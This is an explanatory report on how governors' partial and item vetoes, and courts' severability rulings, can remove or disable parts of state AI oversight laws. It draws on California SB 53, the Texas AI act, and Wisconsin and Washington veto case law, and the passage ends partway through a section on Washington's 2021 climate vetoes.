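# How Partial Vetoes and Severability Rulings Change AI Oversight Laws

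## How a law can lose a part after the legislature has passed it

State legislatures have written most of the binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. In some states, the governor can use a partial veto to reject part of a bill while the rest becomes law. Once a law exists, a judge may find that part of it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and must then decide whether the rest stays in force, a question lawyers call severability. Either process can leave a state with a law that no legislator voted for in that form. For example, a law might still require companies to file reports after losing the office that was going to read them.

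### From the final vote to the first lawsuit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to developers of the largest AI models, is a convenient bill to follow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed all of its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the new bill as much narrower. The Senate took the final vote on September 13, 2025, by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), an online record of the bill's progress. Newsom signed it on September 29.

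A bill that has passed can first lose text when it reaches the governor. Newsom could only sign or refuse SB 53 as a whole. In Washington State, according to TVW's *Legislative Branch Explained* (2026), a guide from the state's public affairs broadcaster, the governor has four options: sign the bill, veto all of it, veto whole sections of it, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law unsigned. The governor has five days to act, or twenty after adjournment, not counting Sundays, under the constitutional text on FindLaw. Two thirds of both houses can override a veto. Washington's bill on AI companion chatbots, HB 2225, passed on March 12, 2026, the last day of the session, and legislators who want to override a veto of such a late bill ordinarily have to wait until they next meet.

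Some governors change text instead of deleting it. In an amendatory veto, the governor returns the bill with proposed changes, which the legislature may accept or reject. In New York, the governor and the legislature can agree on a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites the law just signed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which covers large AI models, in December 2025 under such an agreement, and signed the chapter amendment on March 27, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this process.

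The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 when Newsom signed it. A numbered chapter like this is a session law, the exact text that the legislature enacted. Officials then sort its contents into the state's code, which arranges the law by subject. SB 53 went into the Business and Professions, Government, and Labor codes. Its severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes a part, is in a closing section that the legislature assigned to no code. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 1.08.017* allows the official who compiles that state's code to leave such clauses out without changing their effect. Anyone who wants to know what might survive a lawsuit therefore has to check the session law.

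Next comes the effective date. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Washington's default is 90 days after the legislature adjourns, but HB 2225 has a later date, January 1, 2027, to give companies time to prepare. Opponents can use the interval to sue. NetChoice, a trade association of large online companies, challenged California's children's design code in 2022 before that law took effect, a history that the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) recounts. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.)

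Part of a law can also lapse without a veto or a lawsuit. The Washington State Legislature's *Bill Drafting Guide* contains a model "null and void" clause, under which an act, or a single section of it, lapses unless the budget funds it by a set date and mentions it by number. Washington's voters can order a referendum on part of a law unless the act carries an emergency clause, which also lets an act take effect early. The governor can veto the emergency clause, so the guide warns drafters not to put the effective dates of other sections in the same section, because the veto would remove those dates too.

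### What an AI oversight statute is made of

SB 53 has most of the usual parts but lacks a cure period and a standing council. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* is a better example of those two parts. It became the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

SB 53 begins with sixteen findings about why the legislature acted. They impose no duties, but judges use findings to work out what legislators intended. The Ninth Circuit counted the design code's findings among the evidence on whether that law could stand without one of its parts. In a similar dispute over SB 53, a company could quote the finding that calls timely reporting of safety incidents "essential" to argue that the act makes no sense without the reports. The state could quote the findings that praise whistleblower protection and public disclosure to argue that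 the rest of the act should survive. The act ends with a separate set of findings, which California's constitution requires whenever a statute limits public access to official records. The confidentiality of SB 53's incident reports depends on them.

Most of the law's other provisions depend on its definitions, which settle whom it covers. A "frontier developer" under SB 53 is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level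 help with a biological weapon. If a court struck the definition of a frontier developer, the duties would bind nobody. The ruling would also affect SB 53's whistleblower chapter in the Labor Code, which repeats the definition of catastrophic risk in full but adopts "frontier developer" by cross-reference. In Texas, two older privacy laws now take their definition of an AI system from the new act, so striking that definition would affect them too.

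The law's main purpose is to impose duties on companies. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, and large ones must add summaries of the risk assessments they made under their frameworks. Without the framework, there would be no such assessments to summarize, and the ban on misleading statements about complying with the framework would have no effect. The basic transparency report, which covers details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, could stand alone.

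The Office of Emergency Services, an existing California agency, receives developers' reports to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The agency needs the companies' reports to write its yearly public summary of incidents, due from 2027, and the companies need the agency to set up a channel for receiving the reports.

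An oversight body is an office, commission, task force or advisory group that a statute creates to study, supervise or enforce. SB 53 relies mostly on existing agencies and creates only one body, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Texas created a seven-member Artificial Intelligence Council, which can publish reports and train officials but cannot adopt binding rules. Every prohibition in the Texas act would still work without the council. Removing it would mainly affect a program for testing AI systems under relaxed rules, which a state department must run in consultation with the council. Bodies like this are fairly easy to remove. For example, Washington's governor removed a task force on facial recognition in 2020.

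The enforcement clause sets out who may act against violations and with what penalties. In SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Removing that clause would leave the duties in place with little to enforce them. SB 53 already has a small gap of this kind, since its penalty section names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. The whistleblower chapter would be much less affected, because employees can bring their own suits under it.

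A notice-and-cure provision gives a company a fixed time to fix a violation before the state can penalize it. The Texas Attorney General must send a written notice and then wait 60 days, and may not sue if the company fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its internal policies. A court or governor could not remove this provision cleanly, because the penalty section depends on it. That section makes a person liable if they violate the act "and does not cure the violation under Section 552.104", and it sets fines of $10,000 to $12,000 for curable violations and $80,000 to $200,000 for incurable ones. If only the cure section were struck, the penalty section would refer to a procedure that no longer exists. A cure provision can also be tied to another section that is struck. Courts blocked the cure period in California's design code because it was bound up with a reporting duty that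 they had found unconstitutional.

Funding provisions determine whether the government's part of the law starts. SB 53's consortium exists only if the legislature appropriates money for it. Texas went further and excused state agencies from any mandatory duty under the act in a year when they receive no specific appropriation for it, though they must then report the omission and its cost to the state's budget board. A governor with an item veto, a partial veto limited to items of spending, might therefore be able to stop an oversight body by striking its funding, without changing the statute that created it.

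A severability clause provides that if one part of a law is invalid, the others remain in force. SB 53 has one and the Texas act does not, but neither fact settles whether the rest of the law would survive. In California, the clause creates a presumption in favor of keeping the rest, but courts can also keep the rest of a statute that lacks one. Washington's courts may strike down a whole act despite the clause if removing the invalid part would defeat the act's purpose. Legislators can also write more specific instructions. An inseverability clause provides that if a named part falls, other named parts fall with it. A fallback provision is replacement text that takes effect only if a court strikes down the primary rule. All of these clauses are directed at courts and do not limit a governor's veto.

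### Deleting text and blocking it

A governor can use a partial veto to delete part of a bill before it becomes law, and needs no legal reason beyond cost or dislike of the provision. Except for spending items, Washington's governor cannot strike less than a whole section. *The limits of the veto power* (Makings, 2025) gives an example from that year's tax bills, where Governor Bob Ferguson could not veto a new sales tax on advertising by itself because the legislature had put it in the same section as taxes on several other services. The rule does not require the governor to check that the rest of the bill will work. If there is a gap in what remains, the legislature has to override the veto or pass another bill.

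Unlike a governor using a partial veto, a court can strike part of a law only after somebody sues and shows a legal defect. The court then considers severability, which is whether the rest of the law can stand. California courts ask whether legislators would still have wanted the surviving part if they had foreseen the ruling, or would have preferred no law at all. State law governs the severability of a state statute, even in federal court, so two states with nearly identical AI laws could be left with different parts in force. Legislators cannot override a constitutional ruling by a two-thirds vote, but they can amend the law.

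A court order blocking enforcement is also less final than a veto. The blocked text stays in the statute and can come back into force if a higher court lifts the order. A vetoed section never became law, and only the legislature can bring it back.

Many of the orders that matter come early in a case. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks enforcement while a case is pending. According to the Ninth Circuit, a challenger seeking one must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise probably suffer harm no later remedy could repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. The order rests on a forecast about the case and is in principle short-lived, but it can last for years. The suit over the design code began in 2022 and was still at the preliminary injunction stage in March 2026.

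Trade associations that sue before a law takes effect often bring a facial challenge, which claims that the law is invalid in general. This is harder to win than an as-applied challenge, which covers only the law's effect on the party suing. In free-speech cases, the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) requires a court hearing a facial challenge to establish which activities and actors the law regulates, then weigh the unconstitutional applications against the rest. The challenger must supply the record for that analysis. A company challenging all of SB 53 on its face would have to account for incident reports, published frameworks, whistleblower rules and several sizes of developer. Challenging one reporting duty is easier if the duty raises the same constitutional problem for every company it covers, which is one reason reporting duties are among the parts of these laws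 more vulnerable to challenge.

### Why a US president has no partial veto

Congress once tried to give presidents a similar power. Under the Line Item Veto Act, which President Bill Clinton signed on April 9, 1996, a president could sign a bill and then, within five days, cancel certain spending items and tax benefits, as the Clinton Presidential Library's *Veto Power* explains. Despite its name, the act gave presidents power over text that had already become law. The City of New York and the Snake River Potato Growers sued and won in the district court, and the Supreme Court affirmed in *Clinton v. City of New York* on June 25, 1998. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the opinion, which five other justices joined, according to Nicola's Congressional Research Service summary, *Line Item Veto Act Unconstitutional*.

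The decision rests on the Constitution's Presentment Clause. Once both houses have passed a bill, it goes to the president, who signs it if he approves and otherwise returns it. The clause does not let him keep most of a bill and discard the rest. When the president cancelled an item after signing, he changed the statute into a version that neither house had passed.

That reasoning concerns federal bills. A federal AI bill would become law whole or not at all, and after that only Congress or the courts could remove any part of it. Governors get their veto powers from state constitutions, some of which let them approve a bill in part.

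## Which governors can veto part of a bill, and how much of it

Forty-four of the fifty governors can strike part of a bill and sign the rest. In nearly all of those states, this power is an item veto over spending. Most governors would therefore have to sign or reject the whole of a bill that only imposed duties on AI developers and appropriated nothing. Washington's governor can remove whole sections of such a bill. Wisconsin's governor can make finer cuts than any other governor, down to single digits, but only in bills that appropriate money.

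The Spokesman-Review's *As lawsuit against Inslee gets Supreme Court hearing, lawmakers, activists express concerns* attributes the count of 44 states with an item veto to the National Conference of State Legislatures, while Ballotpedia's *Line item veto authority* attributes it to the National Association of State Budget Officers. The Book of the States' *The Governors* (2019), a table that the Council of State Governments compiled from a survey of governors' offices, lists the six exceptions as Indiana, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Vermont. There has been little sign of change since. In March 2026, CSG Midwest's *Extent of Wisconsin governors’ veto authority again in hands of voters* still described Indiana as the only Midwestern state without an item veto.

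The survey recorded whether each governor could strike the amounts in an appropriation, its language, or both. The table below uses those answers, but Washington, Oregon and Wisconsin have their own rows because their constitutions give the governor extra veto powers.

| What the governor can strike | States | Choice on a bill that appropriates nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sections of any bill, and items of spending | Washington | Sign, veto whole, or veto sections |
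| Items of spending, and emergency clauses in any new bill | Oregon | Sign, veto whole, or strike the emergency clause |
| Words and digits anywhere in a bill that appropriates money | Wisconsin | Sign or veto whole |
| Amounts and language in appropriations | Alabama, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania (language only), West Virginia, Wyoming | Sign or veto whole |
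| Amounts in appropriations | Alaska, Connecticut, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Nebraska, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas | Sign or veto whole |
| Items of spending, with no further detail in the survey | Arizona, Delaware, Georgia, Kansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Utah, Virginia | Sign or veto whole |
| Nothing less than the whole bill | Indiana, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Rhode Island, Vermont | Sign or veto whole |

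The table does not cover the power some governors have to return a bill with proposed changes. The answers are seven years old and came from the governors' own offices, so a legislature might dispute some of them.

Legislatures often attach conditions to money, such as a rule that a department may spend a sum only on independent audits. Some governors use the item veto to delete these conditions, and their success depends heavily on how their state's constitution words the power. A governor who deleted the audit condition could keep the money in the budget and free the department to spend it on something else. Abney and Lauth, in *Gubernatorial Use of the Item Veto for Narrative Deletion*, call it a common misconception that governors use the item veto mainly to cut dollar figures.

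### Washington and Oregon

Washington's governor can veto individual sections of ordinary policy bills. In 2021 Governor Jay Inslee signed a carbon cap-and-trade bill but vetoed a section that required the state to consult tribes before new climate projects. He objected that the section differed from the state's existing government-to-government approach, and later argued that its wording would have let any tribe cancel any project. The tribes had worked to get the section into the bill, and one activist said it had helped the bill pass. Representative Mike Chapman said he would not have voted for the bill without the consultation language, according to The Spokesman-Review. The veto removed that language while the rest of the bill became law. The legislature sued over other partial vetoes Inslee made that spring, and Washington's courts have had to decide what counts as a section.

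Oregon's governor has a much smaller power over ordinary bills. Article V, section 15a, of the state's constitution allows the governor to strike an emergency clause from any new bill. As in Washington, an emergency clause lets a law take effect early and prevents a referendum on it. Striking the clause from an AI bill would delay the law and allow a referendum, but it would not change any of the law's duties.

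Washington appears to be the only state where the governor can remove substantive provisions from a bill that spends no money. *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto* (Champagne, Duros and Kasper, 2019) describes the usual state power as a power over appropriation bills, and calls Wisconsin's unique in how far it lets the governor alter those bills.

### Wisconsin: words and digits, but only in money bills

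Wisconsin voters created the partial veto in 1930, after two decades of argument over bills that packed many appropriations together. In 1913 Governor Francis McGovern complained that the legislature had put four fifths of nearly $25 million into such bills and reported them so late that he had little choice but to accept them whole. The senator who requested the amendment wanted governors to be able to veto "items", but the draft said "Appropriation bills may be approved in whole or in part by the governor". The choice of "part" turned out to matter a great deal, though Champagne and colleagues found nothing in the drafting record to explain it.

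Wisconsin's supreme court first considered the power in *Wisconsin Telephone Company v. Henry* (1935). The governor had kept the appropriations in an emergency relief bill but struck its declaration of legislative intent and the agency it created to administer the money. An ordinary item veto would have removed the money and left the agency. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (2025), the court upheld both vetoes. It read "part" more broadly than "item" and allowed the governor to strike any separable part of an appropriation bill if what remained was a complete and workable law.

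In 1978 the same court described this test as one of severability. The court looks only at whether the remaining text works, and not, as California's courts do, at whether legislators would have wanted it. In a 1976 case it had accepted a veto in which the governor deleted words so that an optional local referendum on exceeding tax limits became mandatory.

Wisconsin governors used the partial veto sparingly at first. Warren Knowles made 27 partial vetoes in the 1969 budget, and Tommy Thompson made 457 in the 1991 budget. Governors also began striking individual letters to spell new words, a practice known as the "Vanna White" veto after the game-show host who turns over letters. The state supreme court upheld it in 1988, but voters banned it in 1990. In 2008 voters also banned the "Frankenstein" veto, in which a governor made a new sentence from parts of two or more others. The 1990 amendment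 mentions only letters and words, so governors could still strike digits.

Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers used his partial veto in 2023 to extend a two-year increase in school districts' revenue limits to 402 years. The budget bill raised the limit by $325 per pupil for "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Evers struck words, digits and a hyphen to leave the range 2023–2425. The senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly never voted on it.

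Two taxpayers challenged the veto before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025). They agreed that it met the court's earlier tests, which they did not ask the court to abandon: the bill contained an appropriation, the remaining text was workable, the result was still about school funding, and Evers had neither made new words by crossing out letters nor merged sentences. They argued that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years, and that the 1990 ban on making new words should also cover new numbers. For the first argument, they relied on a 1995 decision that let a governor cross out an appropriation of $350,000 and write in $250,000 because the smaller sum was part of the larger.

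The court rejected both arguments, four votes to three. It held that letters and digits are different, and that the reasoning in the 1995 case concerned written-in appropriation amounts, whereas Evers had only deleted text. Only three justices joined the passage on the 1995 case, and the fourth member of the majority, Justice Rebecca Dallet, wrote separately. A future court would therefore have more room to reconsider the "part" argument than the one about digits.

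The majority also pointed out that legislators could avoid the partial veto by keeping policy out of appropriation bills. A second ruling that year showed that this works. The legislature had created an Office of Literacy in one act and, in another, set up accounts to fund the office but put no money in them. Evers partially vetoed the second bill to merge the accounts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held unanimously that a bill must itself set aside public money to count as an appropriation bill, and that a governor can veto any other bill only in its entirety. When a partial veto is invalid, the affected text takes effect as the legislature drafted it, so the accounts stayed separate. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor’s Partial Veto Authority*, concludes that the legislature can protect a bill creating a new program by putting the funding in separate legislation.

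On November 3, 2026, Wisconsin voters again amended the state constitution, narrowly approving a new limit on the partial veto (Goldstein, 2026, *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means*). The amendment passed with 51% in favor (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). It bars the governor from using a partial veto to create or increase any tax or fee, or to authorize such an increase (Somers, Wisconsin, 2026, *Type C Notice of Referendum*). It limits how a governor may approve a bill, so it does not by itself undo the 2023 veto.

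The new limit does not protect dates, deadlines or agencies. Redman recalls that Governor Scott Walker once turned a one-year moratorium on certain school referendum requests into a 1,000-year one. The new limit would not seem to prevent that, because a moratorium is neither a tax nor a fee. If a Wisconsin bill created an AI safety office, appropriated money for it and gave companies 60 days to cure a violation, the governor could strike the zero and leave a cure period of 6 days. If the bill named another agency that could spend the money, the governor could also strike the office and keep the appropriation, much as in 1935. Both vetoes would probably meet the court's tests, but the governor could make neither if the bill contained no appropriation.

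Wisconsin legislators can override a partial veto with two thirds of the members present in each house, but they last did so in 1985. Kentucky requires only a majority of elected members. Kentucky Legislature's *Vetoed* (2026), the official list for that year's session, shows overrides for 30 of the 32 measures that the governor vetoed whole, but for none of the seven bills with vetoed line items. The list gives no reasons, and the items may have been minor, but it suggests that a legislature willing to override full vetoes will sometimes let vetoes of individual budget lines stand.

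### Removing an oversight body's money

The best-known item veto against an oversight body took place in Texas. In 2013 the legislature budgeted $7.5 million over two years for the Public Integrity Unit, a group of prosecutors in the Travis County district attorney's office who investigated corruption in state government. Governor Rick Perry had threatened to veto the money unless the district attorney, who had pleaded guilty to drunk driving, resigned. She stayed, and Perry struck the item. The unit kept its legal authority but lost its state funding and continued on a smaller scale with county money. A grand jury later indicted Perry, but in 2016 the state's highest criminal court ended the prosecution, holding among other things that the state could not make the veto itself a crime.

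That unit investigated officials, not technology companies, but an AI office with its own budget line would be exposed to a veto in the same way. The funding provisions in SB 53 and the Texas AI act would increase the effect of such a veto. Newsom could keep the CalCompute consortium from forming by striking its appropriation, and a Texas governor could suspend a state agency's mandatory duties under the Texas act by vetoing one item.

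How easily a governor can veto an office's funding depends on how the budget lists the money. Perry could remove the Public Integrity Unit's funding because the legislature had listed it separately. If an office's money is part of a large department's general appropriation, the governor may have to veto the whole sum, which would be far more damaging politically. Some governors can avoid this with a reduction veto, which lowers an amount without deleting it. Utah Policy's *Governors veto power across the country* lists it as a separate kind of power.

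Vetoes can also affect an oversight body's staffing without threatening its existence. The Wisconsin Legislative Reference Bureau's *Executive Partial Veto of 2025 Senate Bill 45* (2025), which reprints Evers's message on that year's budget, lists vetoes headed "Positions for the Legislative Audit Bureau" and "Funding for Actuarial Audit Services". The Audit Bureau is the legislature's own auditor. Such a veto does less damage than Perry's but is less likely to draw attention.

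### Governors who had to reject the whole bill

The item veto has not mattered for most AI legislation so far, because the governor objected to the rules themselves. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is the clearest example. Legal Dive reported that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or used very large computing resources in training. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down quickly and, from 2026, undergo an annual third-party audit. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The bill also protected whistleblowers.

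Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of models. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive ones "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system would make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He accepted that California might need to act alone, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

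With a section veto, Newsom could have struck the audit and shutdown requirements and signed the whistleblower protections, which would then have become law a year before SB 53 enacted a version of them. His complaint about scope would have been much harder to resolve by deletion, because it concerned the definition of a covered model. The main duties depended on that definition, so striking it would have left them applying to no one. Fixing it required new text, which only the legislature could write. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

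Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, objected to the whole approach of HB 2094, a 2025 bill on high-risk AI systems. In his *Governor's Veto* (2025), he wrote that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He called the framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and especially burdensome for smaller firms without large legal departments, and predicted that the state would lose jobs and investment. Youngkin could have returned the bill with proposed amendments, but his reasons suggest that small changes would not have satisfied him.

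New York's bill on AI accuracy warnings had even less to cut, because it consisted essentially of one duty. Anyone who owned, operated or licensed a generative AI system would have had to display a clear notice on its interface that the output "may be inaccurate". The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, but Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would reach artistic and expressive content never meant to be factual, and said it might present constitutional problems. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had made a similar constitutional argument when lobbying against it.

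Like Newsom, Hochul objected that the bill covered too much, and she could have resolved that objection only by adding an exception. She had obtained changes to the RAISE Act through a chapter amendment, but this time there was no agreement. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, believed he had already worked out flexible wording with the industry and hoped to reach a compromise with the governor's office in the 2027 session.

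## How Washington courts decide what a section is

Washington's governor can strike only whole sections of an ordinary bill, so what the governor can veto depends on where each section begins and ends. Legislators number the sections when they write a bill, and for about a century governors and legislators have disputed whether that numbering is binding. Since 1988 the state's Supreme Court has generally accepted the legislature's numbering, except when legislators arranged a bill's sections to defeat a veto.

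The governor's partial veto power comes from article III, section 12 of the state constitution. When a bill contains "several sections or appropriation items", the governor may object to one or more of them "while approving other portions of the bill", but "may not object to less than an entire section". However, if a section contains appropriation items, the governor may strike any of those items and keep the rest of the section. The governor must attach a statement of reasons, and the rejected parts "shall not take effect unless passed over the governor's objection", according to FindLaw's *Washington Constitution Art. 3, § 12. Veto Powers*.

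Suppose one section of an AI bill requires developers both to publish safety plans and to report incidents. A governor who objects only to the incident reports must strike both duties or accept both. If the reporting duty has its own section, the governor can strike it alone. But the constitution does not define "section", and governors have tried to treat smaller pieces of a bill as sections.

### How governors came to strike single clauses

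Washington's original 1889 constitution let governors object to "sections or items" of any bill. For most of the state's history, governors vetoed whole bills, whole sections or whole spending items. Two state Supreme Court decisions broadened this power. In 1934 the court held that a "section" could be any part of a bill with its own separate subject, however the legislature had labeled it. In 1960 it held that an "item" did not have to be in an appropriation bill.

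Governors began to cut sentences and clauses out of policy bills. The practice peaked around 1971 and 1972, when the governor made 149 partial vetoes, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *Washington State Motorcycle Dealers Ass'n v. State* (1988). Of these, 123 removed less than a section from a non-appropriation bill. In 1973 Governor Dan Evans struck paragraphs and clauses from a landlord and tenant act, which left the act favoring tenants far more than the version legislators had passed.

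In 1974, legislators asked voters to limit the governor's veto power. Supporters wrote in the official voters' pamphlet that governors were acting as "an unseparated third house of the Legislature". The Washington Policy Center's *Governor telegraphs appetite for future unconstitutional line-item vetoes* reprints their slogan, "Help Rid Your State of One-Man Lawmaking". (The center is a free-market think tank that opposed the vetoes described below.) Voters approved the change as the 62nd Amendment, which confined the item veto to appropriations and barred governors from striking less than an entire section of any other bill. It also let legislators reconvene within 45 days of adjournment, for up to five days, to reconsider vetoes if two thirds of the members of each house petition for it.

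### Two tests that the court abandoned

The amendment settled how much a governor could strike but did not specify who decides what a section is. For some years the court kept using two tests it had developed under the old text.

Under the "affirmative-negative" test, which dates from about 1910, a governor could use a partial veto to stop something from becoming law but not to produce a result the legislature had not intended. In 1977 the court relied on this test to invalidate Evans's landlord and tenant vetoes. But most deletions do both. If a governor struck an exemption for small companies from an AI bill, the veto would only remove words, but it would impose duties on companies that legislators had meant to spare. The court abandoned the test in 1984 as "unworkable and subjective", objecting that nobody could predict which vetoes would survive and that judges were substituting their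 own judgment for the legislature's.

The "separate subject" test came from the 1934 decision. Under it, judges upheld a veto if the struck words dealt with a distinct and independent subject. The court used this test as late as 1980, in a case about a one-sentence bill that created several judgeships and set the date for electing the new judges. The court let Governor Dixy Lee Ray strike the election provision, even though the amendment was already in force.

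A lawsuit over a 1985 law on motorcycle dealerships ended the separate subject test. The law had 15 numbered sections. Governor Booth Gardner vetoed four entire sections and struck language in 20 places within others. The dealers' association sued, and the legislature joined the suit on its side. The trial judge reviewed the 20 passages one at a time, upheld 13 of the vetoes and rejected seven, and called the task "frankly, extremely difficult".

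In 1988 the Supreme Court voided all 20 and left the four whole-section vetoes in place. It overruled its 1980 decision and held that voters had meant what they wrote, so a governor who objects to any part of a section in an ordinary bill can veto only the entire section. Because its earlier rulings had misled governors, the court applied the new rule only to this bill and to later vetoes.

Justice James Dolliver dissented, joined by one other justice. He accepted that the governor could not veto less than a section, but argued that the amendment had not given legislators the final power to decide what a section was. A sponsor had told the Senate that the aim was to restore the veto as people had understood it until 1959. The 1934 decision, which left the definition of a section to the courts, was still good law then. This historical argument is strong. The majority's reading of "entire"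 is hard to fault, but the majority said much less about who defines "section".

### 103 repeals in one section

The 1988 majority did not see a serious risk that legislators would arrange a bill's sections to frustrate a veto. Within six years, the legislature passed a bill in which one section contained 103 numbered subsections, each repealing an existing act or a section of one. Governor Mike Lowry vetoed two of the subsections to keep the laws they would have repealed. The legislature sued, and the trial court followed the 1988 rule and found the vetoes invalid.

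The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling in 1997. According to FindLaw's *Washington State Legislature v. Lowry*, the court held that the legislature's choice of sections is conclusive unless legislators obviously designed it to get around the veto and it is "a palpable attempt at dissimulation", a phrase from a 1933 case. Each of the 103 subsections repealed at least one full section of law, so the court treated each as a "de facto" section that the governor could veto. Otherwise Lowry would have had to accept two repeals he opposed or lose about a hundred that he did not mind.

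The court refused to define manipulation further because it feared a definition would give both sides "guidelines for evasion". It said it would step in "rarely, and reluctantly". Under later opinions, the inquiry is objective. Judges look at the text's history, form and practical effect, and a governor does not have to prove that any legislator acted in bad faith.

*Lowry* also dealt with budget bills, in which Washington's legislature tends to give an agency a lump sum and attach conditions called provisos. The court held that a proviso with a fiscal purpose in a general budget bill is an appropriation item, whether or not it mentions an amount of money. The governor could therefore strike a rule that only commissioned officers may have State Patrol vehicles. Vetoing a proviso can also reduce an agency's money. One budget gave a department $41,497,000 and required it to spend $171,000 of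 that solely on a program to house agencies together. When Governor Lowry vetoed the condition, the department lost the $171,000. An AI office that depended on a proviso of that kind would lose its funding if the governor vetoed it. Vetoing a proviso that only caps spending on a program does not automatically lower the agency's total.

Two years later, in a case against Governor Gary Locke, the court considered what counts as a whole proviso. The budget provided about $73 million for child care assistance and required families to make monthly copayments, with the payment schedule in three lettered paragraphs. Locke struck the schedule but kept the sentence requiring the copayments. Governors had already vetoed the copayment provision twice in other bills, which made the court suspicious enough to stop deferring to the legislature's layout. It read the text independently and still decided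 that the sentence and the schedule formed one proviso. Locke's veto was invalid because he had removed only part of it.

### One sentence, vetoed seven times

The next major dispute began with the 2019 transportation budget. One section funded nine grant programs, mostly for public transit. In seven of them, the legislature had added the sentence "Fuel type may not be a factor in the grant selection process," which barred the state from favoring electric buses over diesel ones. Governor Jay Inslee struck the sentence all seven times and left the money in place. His office said the sentence affected nearly $190 million in grants and contradicted a statute requiring the transportation department to consider energy efficiency.

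The Democratic-controlled legislature sued Governor Jay Inslee, also a Democrat. A trial judge ruled for the legislature in June 2020, and the state Supreme Court affirmed 7–2 in *Washington State Legislature v. Inslee* on November 10, 2021. The court presumed that a whole appropriation item is a full subsection of the budget bill. A governor can defeat that presumption only by showing that legislators clearly tried to get around the veto.

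The court found no sign that legislators had drafted the section to avoid a veto. They had formatted it in their usual way, with a sum of money followed by conditions on its use. The governor had never vetoed the sentence before, and it had gone in and out of the bill during ordinary bargaining. The sentence also directly concerned the money in the section, unlike the copayment rules in the Locke case, which concerned what families owed. Inslee argued that legislators could have put the condition in its own subsection. The court replied that "there is always another way to structure any given bill", so accepting his argument would eliminate the deference rule.

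Inslee could still have removed the sentence by vetoing each grant program in which it appeared, including one that provided $2 million for transit coordination. An AI office's budget could carry a similar condition, such as a ban on using the money to audit private companies. If the condition and the money were in the same subsection, the governor would have to veto both to remove the condition.

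Inslee also argued that the sentence was unconstitutional regardless of the veto. Washington's constitution limits each bill to one subject, and the court has long held that a budget bill may put conditions on spending but may not change substantive law. Three signs suggest that a provision changes substantive law: legislators have already dealt with the policy in a separate bill, it lasts beyond the two-year budget, or it defines people's rights or their eligibility for services. The court found none of these in the fuel sentence, which in its view only told a department not to adopt a new criterion for two years. It also rejected a related claim that the sentence had amended the grant statute without setting out that statute in full.

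Justice Mary Yu dissented, joined by Chief Justice Steven González. She objected mainly that the majority had applied a rule about sections to items of spending, which the constitution treats separately. She would have judged the sentence by what it did. Because it placed a distinct condition on how an agency could spend money, she considered it a whole proviso that the governor could strike. She also pointed out that the majority's presumption came from a footnote in *Lowry*, and that the court in the same decision had upheld the veto of a single sentence inside a larger subsection without looking for any manipulation. The majority conceded "some tension" between the footnote and that result, but followed the footnote. Yu's reading of *Lowry* seems better, but the majority's rule is now the law.

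### The climate vetoes of 2021

Six months before that ruling, while his appeal was pending, Inslee made several more vetoes of the same kind. He struck the fuel sentence again from the 2021 transportation budget. He also vetoed parts of two climate bills that he signed on May 17, 2021. Some moderate Democrats in the Senate had agreed to support the bills only if the new programs could not start until a separate gas tax increase was in place to pay for roads. Both bills contained this condition, but in different places.

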